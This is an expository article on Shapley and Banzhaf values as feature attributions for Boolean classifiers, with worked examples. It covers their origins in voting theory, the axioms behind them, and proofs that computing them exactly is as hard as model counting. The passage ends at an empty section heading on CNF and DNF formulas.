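# Shapley and Banzhaf values as feature attributions for Boolean classifiers, and the cost of computing them exactly

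## Boolean classifiers and the values of their variables

A Boolean classifier is a function that maps n features, each 0 or 1, to a decision that is also 0 or 1. For example, a lender's rule that accepts or rejects applicants based on whether they have a steady job, a guarantor and a past default is a Boolean classifier with three features. The instance is the input whose classification needs explaining, such as one applicant's three answers. A feature attribution explains the decision by giving each feature a number for its contribution, which is positive if the feature pushed the decision towards 1 and negative if it pushed towards 0.

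The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are two well-studied attributions from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups whose members achieve something jointly. A cooperative game has n players and a function v that gives every set S of players (a coalition) a number v(S), its worth. To explain a classifier, we treat its features as the players and its output with only some of the features "present" as the worth of that coalition. Both values have exact formulas, but the formulas run over all 2^n coalitions. Under mild conditions, a computer can avoid going through them all when the classifier is a decision tree, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrary logical formulas.

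### Two ways to weigh a contribution

When player i joins a coalition S, the worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This difference is i's marginal contribution to S, and it usually depends on who is already there. For the Shapley value, let the players enter a room one at a time, in every possible order, and average i's marginal contribution over all n! orders. If S has k members, then k!(n−k−1)! of the orders put exactly the members of S ahead of i, which gives an equivalent formula:

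Shapley(i) = Σ k!(n−k−1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S without i, and k is the size of S. The Banzhaf value drops the weights:

Banzhaf(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Dividing this sum by 2^(n−1), the number of coalitions without i, gives an average, the normalized Banzhaf value. *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (Karmakar, Monet and colleagues, 2024) treats all of these as one family of scores that differ only in the coefficient before the bracket.

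The Shapley and Banzhaf values weight coalition sizes differently. With three players, the Shapley coefficients are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for k = 0, 1 and 2, while the normalized Banzhaf coefficient is 1/4 for every k. In general, each coalition size has a total Shapley weight of 1/n, regardless of how many coalitions have that size. With 21 players, joining the empty coalition has a weight of 1/21 in the Shapley value but less than one millionth in the normalized Banzhaf value, which depends almost entirely on medium-sized coalitions.

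The formulas come from the study of voting. In *Voting Power Measurement*, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) trace the equal-weights idea to Lionel Penrose, who had the new United Nations in mind. In 1946 Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half when everyone else votes at random. That excess is half the probability that the voter's own vote is decisive. Few people took up the idea. Lloyd Shapley published a value for cooperative games in 1953, and a year later Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied it to legislatures, including the United States Congress, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. A voter's index is the share of orderings of the voters in which that voter is pivotal, turning a losing coalition into a winning one.

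John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented much of Penrose's approach in 1965. The US Supreme Court had just ruled that votes should carry equal worth, and Banzhaf wanted to show what was wrong with meeting that demand by giving legislators unequal numbers of votes. His measure was the raw number of voting combinations in which a legislator can change the outcome. Later users rescaled these counts to add up to 1, and some voting theorists use "normalized" only for that rescaling, not for division by 2^(n−1). Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, called the Banzhaf and Shapley indices comparable but not equivalent, since the Banzhaf index counts swings and the Shapley index counts orders.

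The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both the expected marginal contribution of player i when every other player joins independently with probability p, but they differ in how p is chosen. Fixing p at 1/2 gives the normalized Banzhaf value. Drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1, then using that same p for every other player, gives the Shapley value, because the integral of p^k (1−p)^(n−k−1) over that range is k!(n−k−1)!/n!. Philip Straffin derived the voting version of this result in 1977. Felsenthal and Machover object that the shared p makes the voters act like clones, so the index no longer describes the voting rule alone.

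### What the axioms fix

Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a value should satisfy. The encyclopedia entry *Shapley value* (Sobolev) lists the original three, and *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) uses the now more common set of four. Efficiency requires the players' values to add up to the worth of all players together (minus the worth of the empty coalition, if that is not zero). Symmetry requires players with interchangeable roles to get equal values. The null-player axiom gives 0 to any player who never changes the worth of a coalition. Additivity requires a player's value in the sum of two games with the same players to equal the sum of the player's values in each game.

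To prove that only one value meets all four conditions, we start with games in which a coalition is worth a number c if it contains every player in a set T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never change a coalition's worth, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable and together get c, so each gets c/|T|. Every game whose empty coalition is worth 0 is a sum of games of this kind, so additivity determines the value for all such games.

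The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity, but not efficiency. Felsenthal and Machover give an example with four voters and a quota of three votes. If the voters have 1, 1, 1 and 0 votes, each of the first three is decisive with probability 1/4, and the normalized Banzhaf values add up to 3/4. If the fourth voter also gets one vote, each voter is decisive with probability 3/8, and the total is 3/2. The first voter has gained influence because any three voters can now meet the quota, whereas before all of the first three had to vote in favor. The same voter's Shapley value has fallen from 1/3 to 1/4 because Shapley values always add up to 1, and that total is now divided equally among four voters instead of three.

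Which behaviour is preferable depends on what one wants to measure. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish power as a share in a fixed prize from power as influence over the outcome, and they argue that decades of confusion in voting theory came from treating influence as something to divide. A classifier has no prize to divide, but there is still a reason to require efficiency if the scores are meant to account for the whole output, though not if they are meant to measure how often a feature changes the decision.

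In machine learning, efficiency became the usual requirement. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) considered explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each feature present, and required them to have three properties. Local accuracy, which is another name for efficiency, means that the base value and the numbers add up to the classifier's output on the instance. Missingness means that absent features get 0. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a feature's marginal contributions stay the same or grow, the feature's score does not drop. Lundberg and Lee showed that only the Shapley value has all three properties, so any other additive method must violate local accuracy or consistency. One such method, for decision trees, credits features in the single order in which the tree tests them. In *Explainable AI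 for Trees* (2019), Lundberg and colleagues observed that its scores add up correctly but violate consistency because they do not average over orders.

The uniqueness results have two limits that matter for Boolean classifiers. First, the 1953 proof requires a rule that applies to every real-valued game. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the proof does not carry over to games whose coalitions are worth only 0 or 1, because the sum of two such games can have coalitions worth 2. Pradeep Dubey repaired the argument for voting games in 1975, but Felsenthal and Machover find his substitute condition far from compelling. Second, the theorems determine one value for each game but do not determine which game to use.

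### Three games on one classifier

It is difficult to define what it means for only some features to be "present". A classifier with three inputs needs a value for each of them, so someone has to choose values for the absent features.

Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023), in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*, study the plain game, in which the worth of a set S of variables is the value of F when the variables in S are 1 and the others are 0. The definition uses no instance or probabilities. This is the natural game when a variable represents something that can be present or absent, such as a record in a database.

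A baseline game compares an instance with a fixed reference input, called the baseline. Features in a set S keep their values from the instance, and all others take their values from the baseline. The worth of S is the classifier's output on this mixed input, so the game depends on the choice of baseline. The plain game is the special case in which the instance is all ones and the baseline is all zeros.

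The SHAP score, which underlies much of the practical use of Shapley values in machine learning, replaces the single baseline with a probability distribution over inputs. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, define the worth of S as the classifier's expected output given the instance's values for the features in S. A feature in S is therefore one whose value is known, and that value may be 0. They assume that inputs follow a product distribution, in which each feature x independently equals 1 with its own probability p(x). The uniform distribution, with every p(x) equal to 1/2, is the simplest case. If the features are not independent, one also has to choose whether to condition on the known values or paste them into randomly drawn inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two procedures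 agree in general only for independent features.

These games give different numbers for the same classifier and input, so a fast algorithm or hardness proof for one applies to another only if a further argument connects the two.

### A function worked by hand

Kara and colleagues use the example F = X1 AND (X2 OR NOT X3). In the plain game, the coalitions {X1}, {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X3} are worth 1, and the other five are worth 0. The variables can join in six orders, and the table gives each variable's marginal contribution in each order.

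| Order of joining | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | −1 |

Dividing the totals by six gives Shapley values of 5/6 for X1, 1/3 for X2 and −1/6 for X3.

The Banzhaf value depends only on the coalitions. X1 raises the worth from 0 to 1 when it joins the empty set, {X2} or {X2, X3}, and changes nothing when it joins {X3}. X2 changes the worth only when it joins {X1, X3}, raising it by 1. X3 changes the worth only when it joins {X1}, lowering it by 1. The Banzhaf values are therefore 3, 1 and −1, or 3/4, 1/4 and −1/4 after normalization.

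We can check these values using the uniqueness proof. As a polynomial, F equals X1 − X1X3 + X1X2X3. Each product is a game in which a coalition scores only if it contains every variable in the product, so those variables share the product's coefficient equally. X1 gets 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, X2 gets 1/3 because it occurs only in the last product, and X3 gets −1/2 + 1/3 = −1/6.

X3 has a negative value because it occurs under a negation. When X1 is 1 and X2 is 0, raising X3 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0, and raising X3 never changes the output from 0 to 1. Negative values do not arise in voting theory, where an extra supporter never defeats a proposal. If a variable raises the output in some settings and lowers it in others, its contributions can cancel. In the plain game of "exactly one of X1 and X2", both variables have value 0 although the output depends on both, so a value of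 zero does not necessarily mean that a variable is irrelevant.

The Shapley values of F add up to 1, which is F(1,1,1) − F(0,0,0). Each row of the table follows one order of the variables, and the worth starts at F(0,0,0) and ends at F(1,1,1), so the contributions in the row add up to the difference. The Shapley values are the averages of these contributions, so they add up to it too. For a function that is 1 on the all-zeros input, the total can be 0 or −1. The normalized Banzhaf values of F add up to 3/4, which is not a difference between two values of F.

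The attributions for the instance (1,1,1) depend on the game. With the baseline (0,0,1), X3 is 1 whether present or absent, so it has no effect, and X1 and X2 contribute equally to X1 AND X2. For the SHAP score under the uniform distribution, the empty coalition has the value 3/8, because F is 1 on three of the eight inputs. Knowing X1 = 1 raises the expectation to 3/4, knowing X2 = 1 raises it to 1/2, and knowing X3 = 1 lowers it to 1/4. The pairs {X1, X2}, {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} have the values 1, 1/2 and 1/2. The Shapley formula then gives the last row below.

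| Game, for the instance (1,1,1) | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain game (baseline 0,0,0) | 5/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1 |
| Baseline game (baseline 0,0,1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value, uniform distribution | 5/12 | 7/24 | −1/12 | 5/8 |

X1's value is much higher than X2's in one row, equal to it in another and slightly higher in the third. The rows are related because, for independent features, the expected-value game is an average of baseline games. By additivity, each SHAP score is therefore the average of the corresponding Shapley values over all baselines. For F, averaging over the eight possible baselines gives the SHAP scores 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12. The scores also depend on the instance. For the input (1,0,0), which F also accepts, the SHAP score of X3 is 7/24 and that of X2 is −1/12, because X3 = 0 now secures the decision.

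### The cost of the direct method

The values could be computed by hand because three variables form only eight coalitions. In the plain game or a baseline game, the direct method evaluates the classifier once for each of the 2^n coalitions, stores the results and combines them. This takes far fewer steps than listing all n! orders, but 30 features still require about a billion evaluations and 100 features about 10^30. The SHAP score requires the same 2^n outputs, and a naive computation adds them up in about 3^n steps, because each coalition's worth is an average over the inputs that agree with the instance on the coalition's features.

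An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of its input. For attribution, the input is a description of the classifier, and the choice of description can change whether the running time is polynomial. A truth table for 30 features has about a billion rows, and a program can compute Shapley values from it in time polynomial in the table's length. A formula for the same function may fit on one line, and going through all 2^30 rows then takes time exponential in the formula's length. Any claim about running time therefore applies to a particular class of representations, such as decision trees or formulas of a certain shape.

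The class #P, pronounced "sharp P", consists of counting problems in which a computer can check each candidate solution quickly. The standard example is model counting, which means finding #F, the number of satisfying assignments of F. A satisfying assignment is a setting of all the variables on which F is 1. For the function above, #F = 3. A problem is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary formula. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. For example, any consistent AND in an OR of ANDs (a DNF, for disjunctive normal form) gives a satisfying assignment, but counting all the satisfying assignments is #P-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem would prove that P equals NP.

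Complexity theorists compare problems using oracle reductions, also known as Cook or Turing reductions. Problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve A with the help of an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that answers any question of type B in a single step. A fast algorithm for B then yields one for A, and hardness of A implies hardness of B. If each reduces to the other, the problems are polynomial-time equivalent. Kara and colleagues used such reductions to connect computing Shapley values in the plain game with counting satisfying assignments. In these proofs, it matters which functions the algorithm passes to the oracle, since a fast counter for one class of circuits does not help with a function outside that class.

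When exact computation is infeasible, an approximation may be enough. A fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) returns, with high probability, an answer within a chosen relative error, say one per cent, in time polynomial in the size of the input and in the inverse of the error. Averaging over randomly drawn coalitions does not achieve this in general. It gives a small absolute error with little computation, but the relative error can be large. In the plain game of an AND of 40 variables, for example, each normalized Banzhaf value is 2^(−39), and a million random coalitions will almost certainly yield an estimate of zero, which is a relative error of 100 per cent.

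Approximation results that hold for one game can also fail for another. Kara and colleagues note that an FPRAS exists for Shapley values in the database setting, which uses the plain game. Arenas and colleagues proved that, under widely believed complexity assumptions, the SHAP score has no FPRAS even for DNF formulas whose ANDs contain at most two variables and no negation.

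## Why exact attribution is as hard as counting satisfying assignments

The direct method evaluates a classifier on all 2^n coalitions, but computing a single score may not require all these values. In the plain game, a short list of counts of satisfying assignments is enough to compute the scores. For many natural classes of functions, the counts can also be computed from the scores, so a fast algorithm for the scores would give a fast algorithm for counting.

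### Scores as differences of counts

Let F[x:=1] be the function of the other n − 1 variables that results from setting x to 1, and let F[x:=0] be the one that results from setting x to 0. If a coalition S does not contain x, then S ∪ {x} is worth F[x:=1] evaluated at S, and S alone is worth F[x:=0] evaluated at S. The Banzhaf value adds up the difference over all S. Adding up the two terms separately gives a formula that Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2023), in *Banzhaf Values for Facts in Query Answering*, use to score database records:

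Banzhaf(F, x) = #F[x:=1] − #F[x:=0]

The Shapley value gives coalitions of different sizes different weights, so it needs the counts by size. Let #_k G be the number of satisfying assignments of G with exactly k variables set to 1, and let c_k be the Shapley coefficient for coalitions of size k. Then

Shapley(F, x) = Σ c_k × (#_k F[x:=1] − #_k F[x:=0])

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. For F = X1 AND (X2 OR NOT X3), the coefficients are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3. The table lists the counts for sizes 0, 1 and 2.

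| Variable x | Counts of F[x:=1] | Counts of F[x:=0] | Differences | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 5/6 |
| X2 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| X3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, −1, 0 | −1 | −1/6 |

These values match the ones computed earlier from orders and coalitions. The Shapley formula has only n terms, so all the difficulty is in computing the counts.

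### Getting the count back

For the Banzhaf value, the reverse direction takes one line. Let y be a fresh variable, one that does not occur in F. Setting y to 1 in F AND y leaves F, and setting it to 0 leaves a function with no satisfying assignments, so

Banzhaf(F AND y, y) = #F − 0 = #F

For the example function, the Banzhaf value of y is 3. If we add y with an OR instead, its value is 2^n − #F, from which we can also compute #F. Computing Banzhaf values is therefore at least as hard as counting satisfying assignments for every class of functions that allows one of these two additions.

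The same trick fails for the Shapley value because it weights satisfying assignments differently depending on their size, the number of variables set to 1. In F AND y there are four players, so the coefficients for coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4. If F has 0, 1, 1 and 1 satisfying assignments of these sizes, the Shapley value of y is 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 5/12. A function with counts 0, 2, 3 and 0 gives the same value, 2/12 + 3/12 = 5/12, but has five satisfying assignments instead of three. Adding up the Shapley values of all variables does not help either, since the total is F(1,…,1) − F(0,…,0), which takes only two evaluations to compute.

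Database researchers had left open whether counting could be reduced to computing Shapley values. Kara and colleagues found a reduction that works for Boolean functions in general. It uses the Shapley values of several modified functions, each of which weights the assignment sizes differently, to solve for the counts.

### Replacing variables by ORs of copies

The modification, called an OR-substitution, replaces a variable X with Z1 OR Z2 OR … OR Zℓ, where the Z's are new variables. An empty OR is also allowed and sets X to 0. Kara and colleagues use this operation in three reductions: from Shapley values to counts by size, from counts by size to plain counts, and from plain counts back to Shapley values.

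The first reduction computes Shapley values from counts by size. The formula above requires the counts of F[x:=1] and F[x:=0], but an OR-substitution can only set a variable to 0. This is enough, because every satisfying assignment of F with k + 1 ones has x equal to either 1 or 0:

#_{k+1} F = #_k F[x:=1] + #_{k+1} F[x:=0]

The counts for x = 1 follow by subtraction.

The second reduction obtains the counts by size from plain counts. Let F^(ℓ) be the function in which every variable has become an OR of ℓ copies. An OR of ℓ copies is 0 in one way, when all copies are 0, and 1 in the remaining 2^ℓ − 1 ways. An assignment of F with k ones therefore corresponds to (2^ℓ − 1)^k assignments of F^(ℓ), so

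#F^(ℓ) = Σ (2^ℓ − 1)^k × #_k F

with k running from 0 to n. The right-hand side is a polynomial in t = 2^ℓ − 1 whose coefficients are the unknown counts by size. A polynomial of degree n has n + 1 coefficients, and its values at n + 1 different points determine them. In matrix form, the powers of t make up a Vandermonde matrix, which is invertible whenever the points are distinct. We therefore ask for #F^(1), …, #F^(n+1) and solve n + 1 linear equations.

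The example function has no satisfying assignment of size 0 and one each of sizes 1, 2 and 3, so its polynomial is t + t² + t³. For ℓ = 1, t = 1 and the count is 3. For ℓ = 2, t = 3 and the count is 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. A direct calculation gives the same count for ℓ = 2. The OR that replaces X1 is 1 for 3 of the 4 assignments to its variables. The part that replaces X2 OR NOT X3 is 0 only if both copies of X2 are 0 and at least one copy of X3 is 1, so it is 1 for 13 of 16 assignments, and 3 × 13 = 39. For ℓ = 3 and ℓ = 4, the counts are 399 and 3,615. The only solution to the four equations is 0, 1, 1, 1, which are the numbers of satisfying assignments of sizes 0 to 3.

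Because the counts are whole numbers, a single ℓ is also enough, provided 2^ℓ − 1 exceeds every possible count. For example, 399 is 1110 in base 7, and its digits are the counts for each size, from size 3 down to size 0.

The third reduction recovers the count from Shapley values. We keep one variable x as it is and replace each of the others by an OR of ℓ copies. As before, we can let all other players join with one shared probability p, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so an OR of ℓ copies equals 1 with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^ℓ. If d_k stands for the difference #_k F[x:=1] − #_k F[x:=0], the Shapley value of x in the new function is

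Σ w_k(ℓ) × d_k, where w_k(ℓ) is the average of q^k (1 − q)^(n−k−1) over all p

Changing ℓ changes the weights but not the differences, so ℓ = 1, …, n gives n equations for n unknowns. They always have a unique solution because, after rescaling each equation, the weights are polynomials in 1/ℓ with the degrees n − 1, n − 2, …, 0. For X1 in the example function:

| ℓ | Weight of d_0 | Weight of d_1 | Weight of d_2 | Shapley value of X1 |
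|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 2/15 | 8/15 | 13/15 |
| 3 | 1/7 | 3/28 | 9/14 | 25/28 |

The only solution is d_0 = d_1 = d_2 = 1, in agreement with the earlier table.

Kara and colleagues (2023) give different weights for this step. They carry over the factor (2^ℓ − 1)^k from the counting identity and leave the coefficient c_k unchanged. This cannot be right, since for ℓ = 2 it would give X1 a Shapley value of 1/3 + 3/6 + 9/3 = 23/6, and no variable of a 0/1 function can have a Shapley value above 1. The coefficient must change because the copies are additional players and Shapley coefficients depend on the number of players. With the weights in the table, the rest of their argument is valid and the theorem holds.

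Once we have the differences for every variable, we add them up for each size k. An assignment with k + 1 ones contributes once for each of its ones, and an assignment with k ones is subtracted once for each of its n − k zeros. The total is therefore

(k + 1) × #_{k+1} F − (n − k) × #_k F

Evaluating F once, at the all-zeros input, gives #_0 F, and each total then gives the next count. In the example, #_0 F = 0 and the totals for k = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0 and 2. The first total gives #_1 F = 1. The second gives 2 × #_2 F − 2 = 0, so #_2 F = 1. The third gives 3 × #_3 F − 1 = 2, so #_3 F = 1. Adding the four counts gives #F = 3.

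### Why the class must be closed

The reductions pass modified functions to the oracle, so the theorem of Kara and colleagues requires the class of functions to be closed under OR-substitution, meaning that replacing variables with ORs of fresh variables always produces another function in the class. For any such class, computing Shapley values, counting satisfying assignments of each size, and counting all satisfying assignments are polynomial-time equivalent.

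Without closure under OR-substitution, counting can be easy while attribution is hard. Consider the functions "y equals F", where F is an arbitrary formula in n other variables. Every setting of those variables allows exactly one value of y, so each function has 2^n satisfying assignments and counting is trivial. However, the Banzhaf value of y is #F − (2^n − #F) = 2 × #F − 2^n, so computing it gives #F and is #P-hard. Interpolation shows that computing the Shapley value of y is also #P-hard. This class is not closed under OR-substitution, because replacing y with y1 OR y2 gives a function with 3 × #F + (2^n − #F) = 2^n + 2 × #F satisfying assignments, and counting is no longer trivial.

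Many classes meet the condition. Kara and colleagues mention CNF formulas without negations whose clauses overlap in an acyclic pattern known as β-acyclicity. An OR-substitution only makes the clauses longer and leaves the pattern intact. Counting takes polynomial time for these formulas, so computing Shapley values does too. A class also qualifies if the modified function can be rewritten in polynomial time as a member of the class, which is how the theorem applies to deterministic and decomposable circuits.

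Each variable can be replaced with an AND of ℓ copies instead of an OR. The identity then becomes #F^(ℓ) = Σ (2^ℓ − 1)^(n−k) × #_k F, which gives 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 for the example function and ℓ = 2. ANDs keep formulas within some classes that ORs do not, such as CNF formulas with two variables per clause and no negations. With two copies of each variable, ORs turn X OR Y into a clause of four variables, but ANDs turn it into (X AND X′) OR (Y AND Y′), which equals four clauses of two variables each.

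Formulas from a fixed database query raise a further difficulty because substitution may produce a formula that belongs to a different query. Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2023), in *When is Shapley Value Computation a Matter of Counting?*, reduce counting by size to Shapley values for broad classes of queries, in many cases without changing the query. They also prove that counting by size is equivalent to computing the probability that a query is true when all uncertain records share a freely chosen probability p. The probability that the query is true is Σ #_k F × p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), and its values at different p again determine the counts.

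### SHAP scores and expected values

For the SHAP score, recovering the count is much easier. The score's game starts from the classifier's expected output, since the empty coalition fixes no feature, and ends at the output M(e) on the instance e. By efficiency, the scores of all features add up to M(e) − E[M]. Under the uniform distribution, E[M] is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, so Arenas and colleagues obtain

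#M = 2^n × (M(e) − sum of the SHAP scores)

For the example function and the instance (1,1,1), the scores add up to 5/8, so the function has 8 × (1 − 5/8) = 3 satisfying assignments. The argument works for any instance, leaves the classifier unchanged, and assumes only that M(e) can be evaluated in polynomial time. Computing SHAP scores is therefore #P-hard for every class of such classifiers for which counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard.

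Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved the converse for product distributions. An oracle that returns E[F] for any choice of the features' probabilities is enough to compute the SHAP scores of F. Their theorem holds for each function individually, so it needs no closure condition.

To see why, assume that the instance is all ones, which only requires renaming the values. Let G be a function of n features, let feature j equal 1 with probability p_j, and let v_k be the sum of the conditional expectations E[G | S = 1] over all sets S of k features. These sums are what the Shapley formula needs. Now choose a number z > 0 and run a two-stage experiment. In the first stage, each feature enters S independently with probability z/(1 + z), and all features in S become 1. In the second stage, the others take random values according to their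 original probabilities. Feature j then equals 1 with probability (p_j + z)/(1 + z), and the features are still independent. Averaging over the possible sets S gives

(1 + z)^n × E_z[G] = Σ z^k × v_k

where E_z is the expectation under the new probabilities. This is once more a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and n + 1 values of z determine them.

To compute the SHAP score of a feature x, Van den Broeck and colleagues apply this to F[x:=1] and F[x:=0]. They can do so without rewriting F, by setting the probability that x = 1 to 1 or 0. For X1 in the example function under the uniform distribution, F[X1:=0] is always 0, and F[X1:=1] is X2 OR NOT X3. The latter has v_0 = 3/4, v_1 = 1 + 1/2 and v_2 = 1. With z = 1, both remaining features equal 1 with probability 3/4, so the expectation is 13/16, and 4 × 13/16 = 13/4 matches 3/4 + 3/2 + 1. Learning that X1 = 1 raises the expectation by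 half the difference between the two functions' expectations, because X1 was already 1 in half the cases. The score is therefore 1/2 × (1/3 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 3/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 5/12, as before.

Changing the probabilities has the same effect as copying variables did above. An OR of two fair coins equals 1 with probability 3/4, so F^(2) is true with probability 39/64, the same as F when each variable's probability is raised from 1/2 to 3/4. Reductions that use a SHAP oracle can vary the probabilities directly, but those for the plain game have to modify the function because that game has no probabilities.

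The two-stage experiment also works with every p_j equal to 0. Then G is evaluated at S, v_k becomes #_k G, and the new probabilities are all z/(1 + z). Shapley values in the plain game therefore reduce to expected values of the same function, with no closure condition. The condition is needed only to recover counts from Shapley values. This asymmetry matters in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions* (2026), whose hardness proofs for SHAP scores use the equivalence with expected values. That equivalence does not hold for Shapley values in general, so the paper defines two auxiliary games for them, one based on fitting weights into a knapsack and one on CNF formulas without negations, and proves each hard by interpolating over a family of related instances.

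### Players who may not take part

Karmakar and colleagues generalize the problem in two ways. They replace the Shapley or Banzhaf weights with any coefficient function c(n, k) that can be computed in polynomial time. They also let each player x take part independently with probability p_x. The expected score of x is its average score over the random set of participants, where its score is 0 if x is absent. If every p_x is 1, this equals the ordinary score. In the SHAP score, by contrast, all features are players and the probabilities apply to the values of the features not yet known.

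Their example is (A AND B) OR (C AND D), in which each variable has a Shapley value of 1/4. Suppose that A, B, C and D are present with probabilities 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Both A and B are present with probability 0.2, and both C and D with probability 0.48. A gets 1/2 if only the first pair is complete and 1/4 if both pairs are, so its expected Shapley value is 0.2 × 0.52 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 0.48 × 1/4 = 0.076. B has the same value, and C and D have 0.216 each.

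Karmakar and colleagues prove that, for every coefficient function of this kind and every class of Boolean functions, computing expected scores reduces to computing expected values. They first express the score through sums over pairs consisting of a set Z of participants and a coalition inside Z, each of a fixed size. They then extract these sums from expected values of F by interpolating twice, choosing the probabilities separately for each round. As with the SHAP score, varying the probabilities removes the need for a closure condition.

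In the other direction, the assumptions depend on the score. For the Shapley value, the reduction relies mainly on efficiency, the property that the values of the participants in Z add up to F(Z) − F(∅), where F(∅) is the output on the all-zeros input. The expected Shapley values of all variables therefore add up to E[F] − F(∅). In the example, 0.076 + 0.076 + 0.216 + 0.216 = 0.584, which is the probability that the formula is true. The only assumption is that F(∅) can be computed in polynomial time, which holds for all the usual representations.

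The Banzhaf value is not efficient, so this argument does not apply to it. Karmakar and colleagues return to the fresh variable, y, and assume that the class allows adding it with an AND or an OR. If y is certain to take part, its expected Banzhaf value in F AND y is the average number of coalitions among the participants on which F is 1. To get E[F] from this number, they also assume that setting variables to 1 keeps a function in the class, and they call it curious that their proof seems to need this.

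The second assumption looks avoidable as long as the probabilities in E[F] are below 1. The participants include all of a coalition S with probability Π p_x, taken over the x in S, so the average number of coalitions with F(S) = 1 is Σ F(S) × Π p_x. For desired probabilities q_x, E[F] is the same sum with q_x/(1 − q_x) in place of p_x, multiplied by the product of all the 1 − q_x. Any ratio above 1 is not a valid probability, but multiplying all the ratios by a small enough number z makes them valid, and interpolating from several such z gives the value at z = 1. For coefficient functions other than the Shapley and Banzhaf ones, Karmakar and colleagues leave the reverse direction to future work.

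### What the equivalence settles and what it leaves open

Where the conditions hold, computing the scores for a class of classifiers takes polynomial time if counting satisfying assignments does, and is #P-hard if counting is. Results from the much older literature on counting therefore apply to attribution. For example, computing the scores is #P-hard for DNF formulas and takes polynomial time for decision trees.

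The difficulty depends on how the function is written. The polynomial X1 − X1X3 + X1X2X3, which gave the Shapley values of the example function directly, makes counting just as easy. A product of m variables equals 1 on 2^(n−m) inputs, so the count is 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents linear-time algorithms for both values when the function is a weighted sum of ANDs or of ORs. DNF formulas remain hard because they join their ANDs with OR instead of adding them, so counting must track overlaps to avoid counting an input more than once when it satisfies several ANDs.

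The equivalence leaves the exponent of the running time open. For a function of 100 variables, the reduction from counts by size to plain counts uses functions with up to 10,100 variables, whose counts can have about 3,000 decimal digits. For one SHAP score, the method of Van den Broeck and colleagues computes a number of expected values proportional to n, then solves the equations in about n³ steps. Algorithms for specific representations are faster. *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering* (Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses decomposition trees, which split a formula into parts that share no variables or into the two cases of a single variable. Its algorithm computes the Banzhaf values of all n variables in time proportional to the size of the tree, while its bound for all Shapley values is larger by a factor of n². Both bounds are polynomial, but with 1,000 variables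 they differ by a factor of a million.

The equivalence does not carry over to approximation, because interpolation magnifies errors. Suppose a counting program returns 40 instead of 39 for #F^(2) and gets the other three counts right. Solving the equations then gives about 2.3 instead of 1 for #_1 F and about −1.1 instead of 0 for #_0 F, so an error of less than 3 per cent makes the result useless. The Banzhaf formula has a similar weakness because it subtracts one count from another. If the counts are 1,000 and 999, an error of 1 per cent in either is about ten times their difference. This is why DNF formulas can have an FPRAS for counting but none for SHAP scores.

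The fresh-variable reduction is an exception because the Banzhaf value of y in F AND y equals #F, without any subtraction or interpolation. If a class of classifiers allows adding "AND y" in this way, any algorithm that approximates Banzhaf values for the class to within 1 per cent also approximates the number of satisfying assignments to within 1 per cent.

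## Formulas written as clauses or terms

A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of variables or negated variables. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of variables or negated variables. The example function F = X1 AND (X2 OR NOT X3) is a CNF with two clauses, and multiplying it out gives the DNF (X1 AND X2) OR (X1 AND NOT X3). A lender might use a DNF to list the patterns that lead to acceptance, or a CNF to list the conditions an applicant must meet.

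Negating a DNF gives a CNF and vice versa. Negation reverses the sign of every marginal contribution, so the scores of NOT F are the scores of F times −1. Every result about the exact scores of one form, or about their relative error, therefore has a counterpart for the other.

### Hard counts for easy formulas

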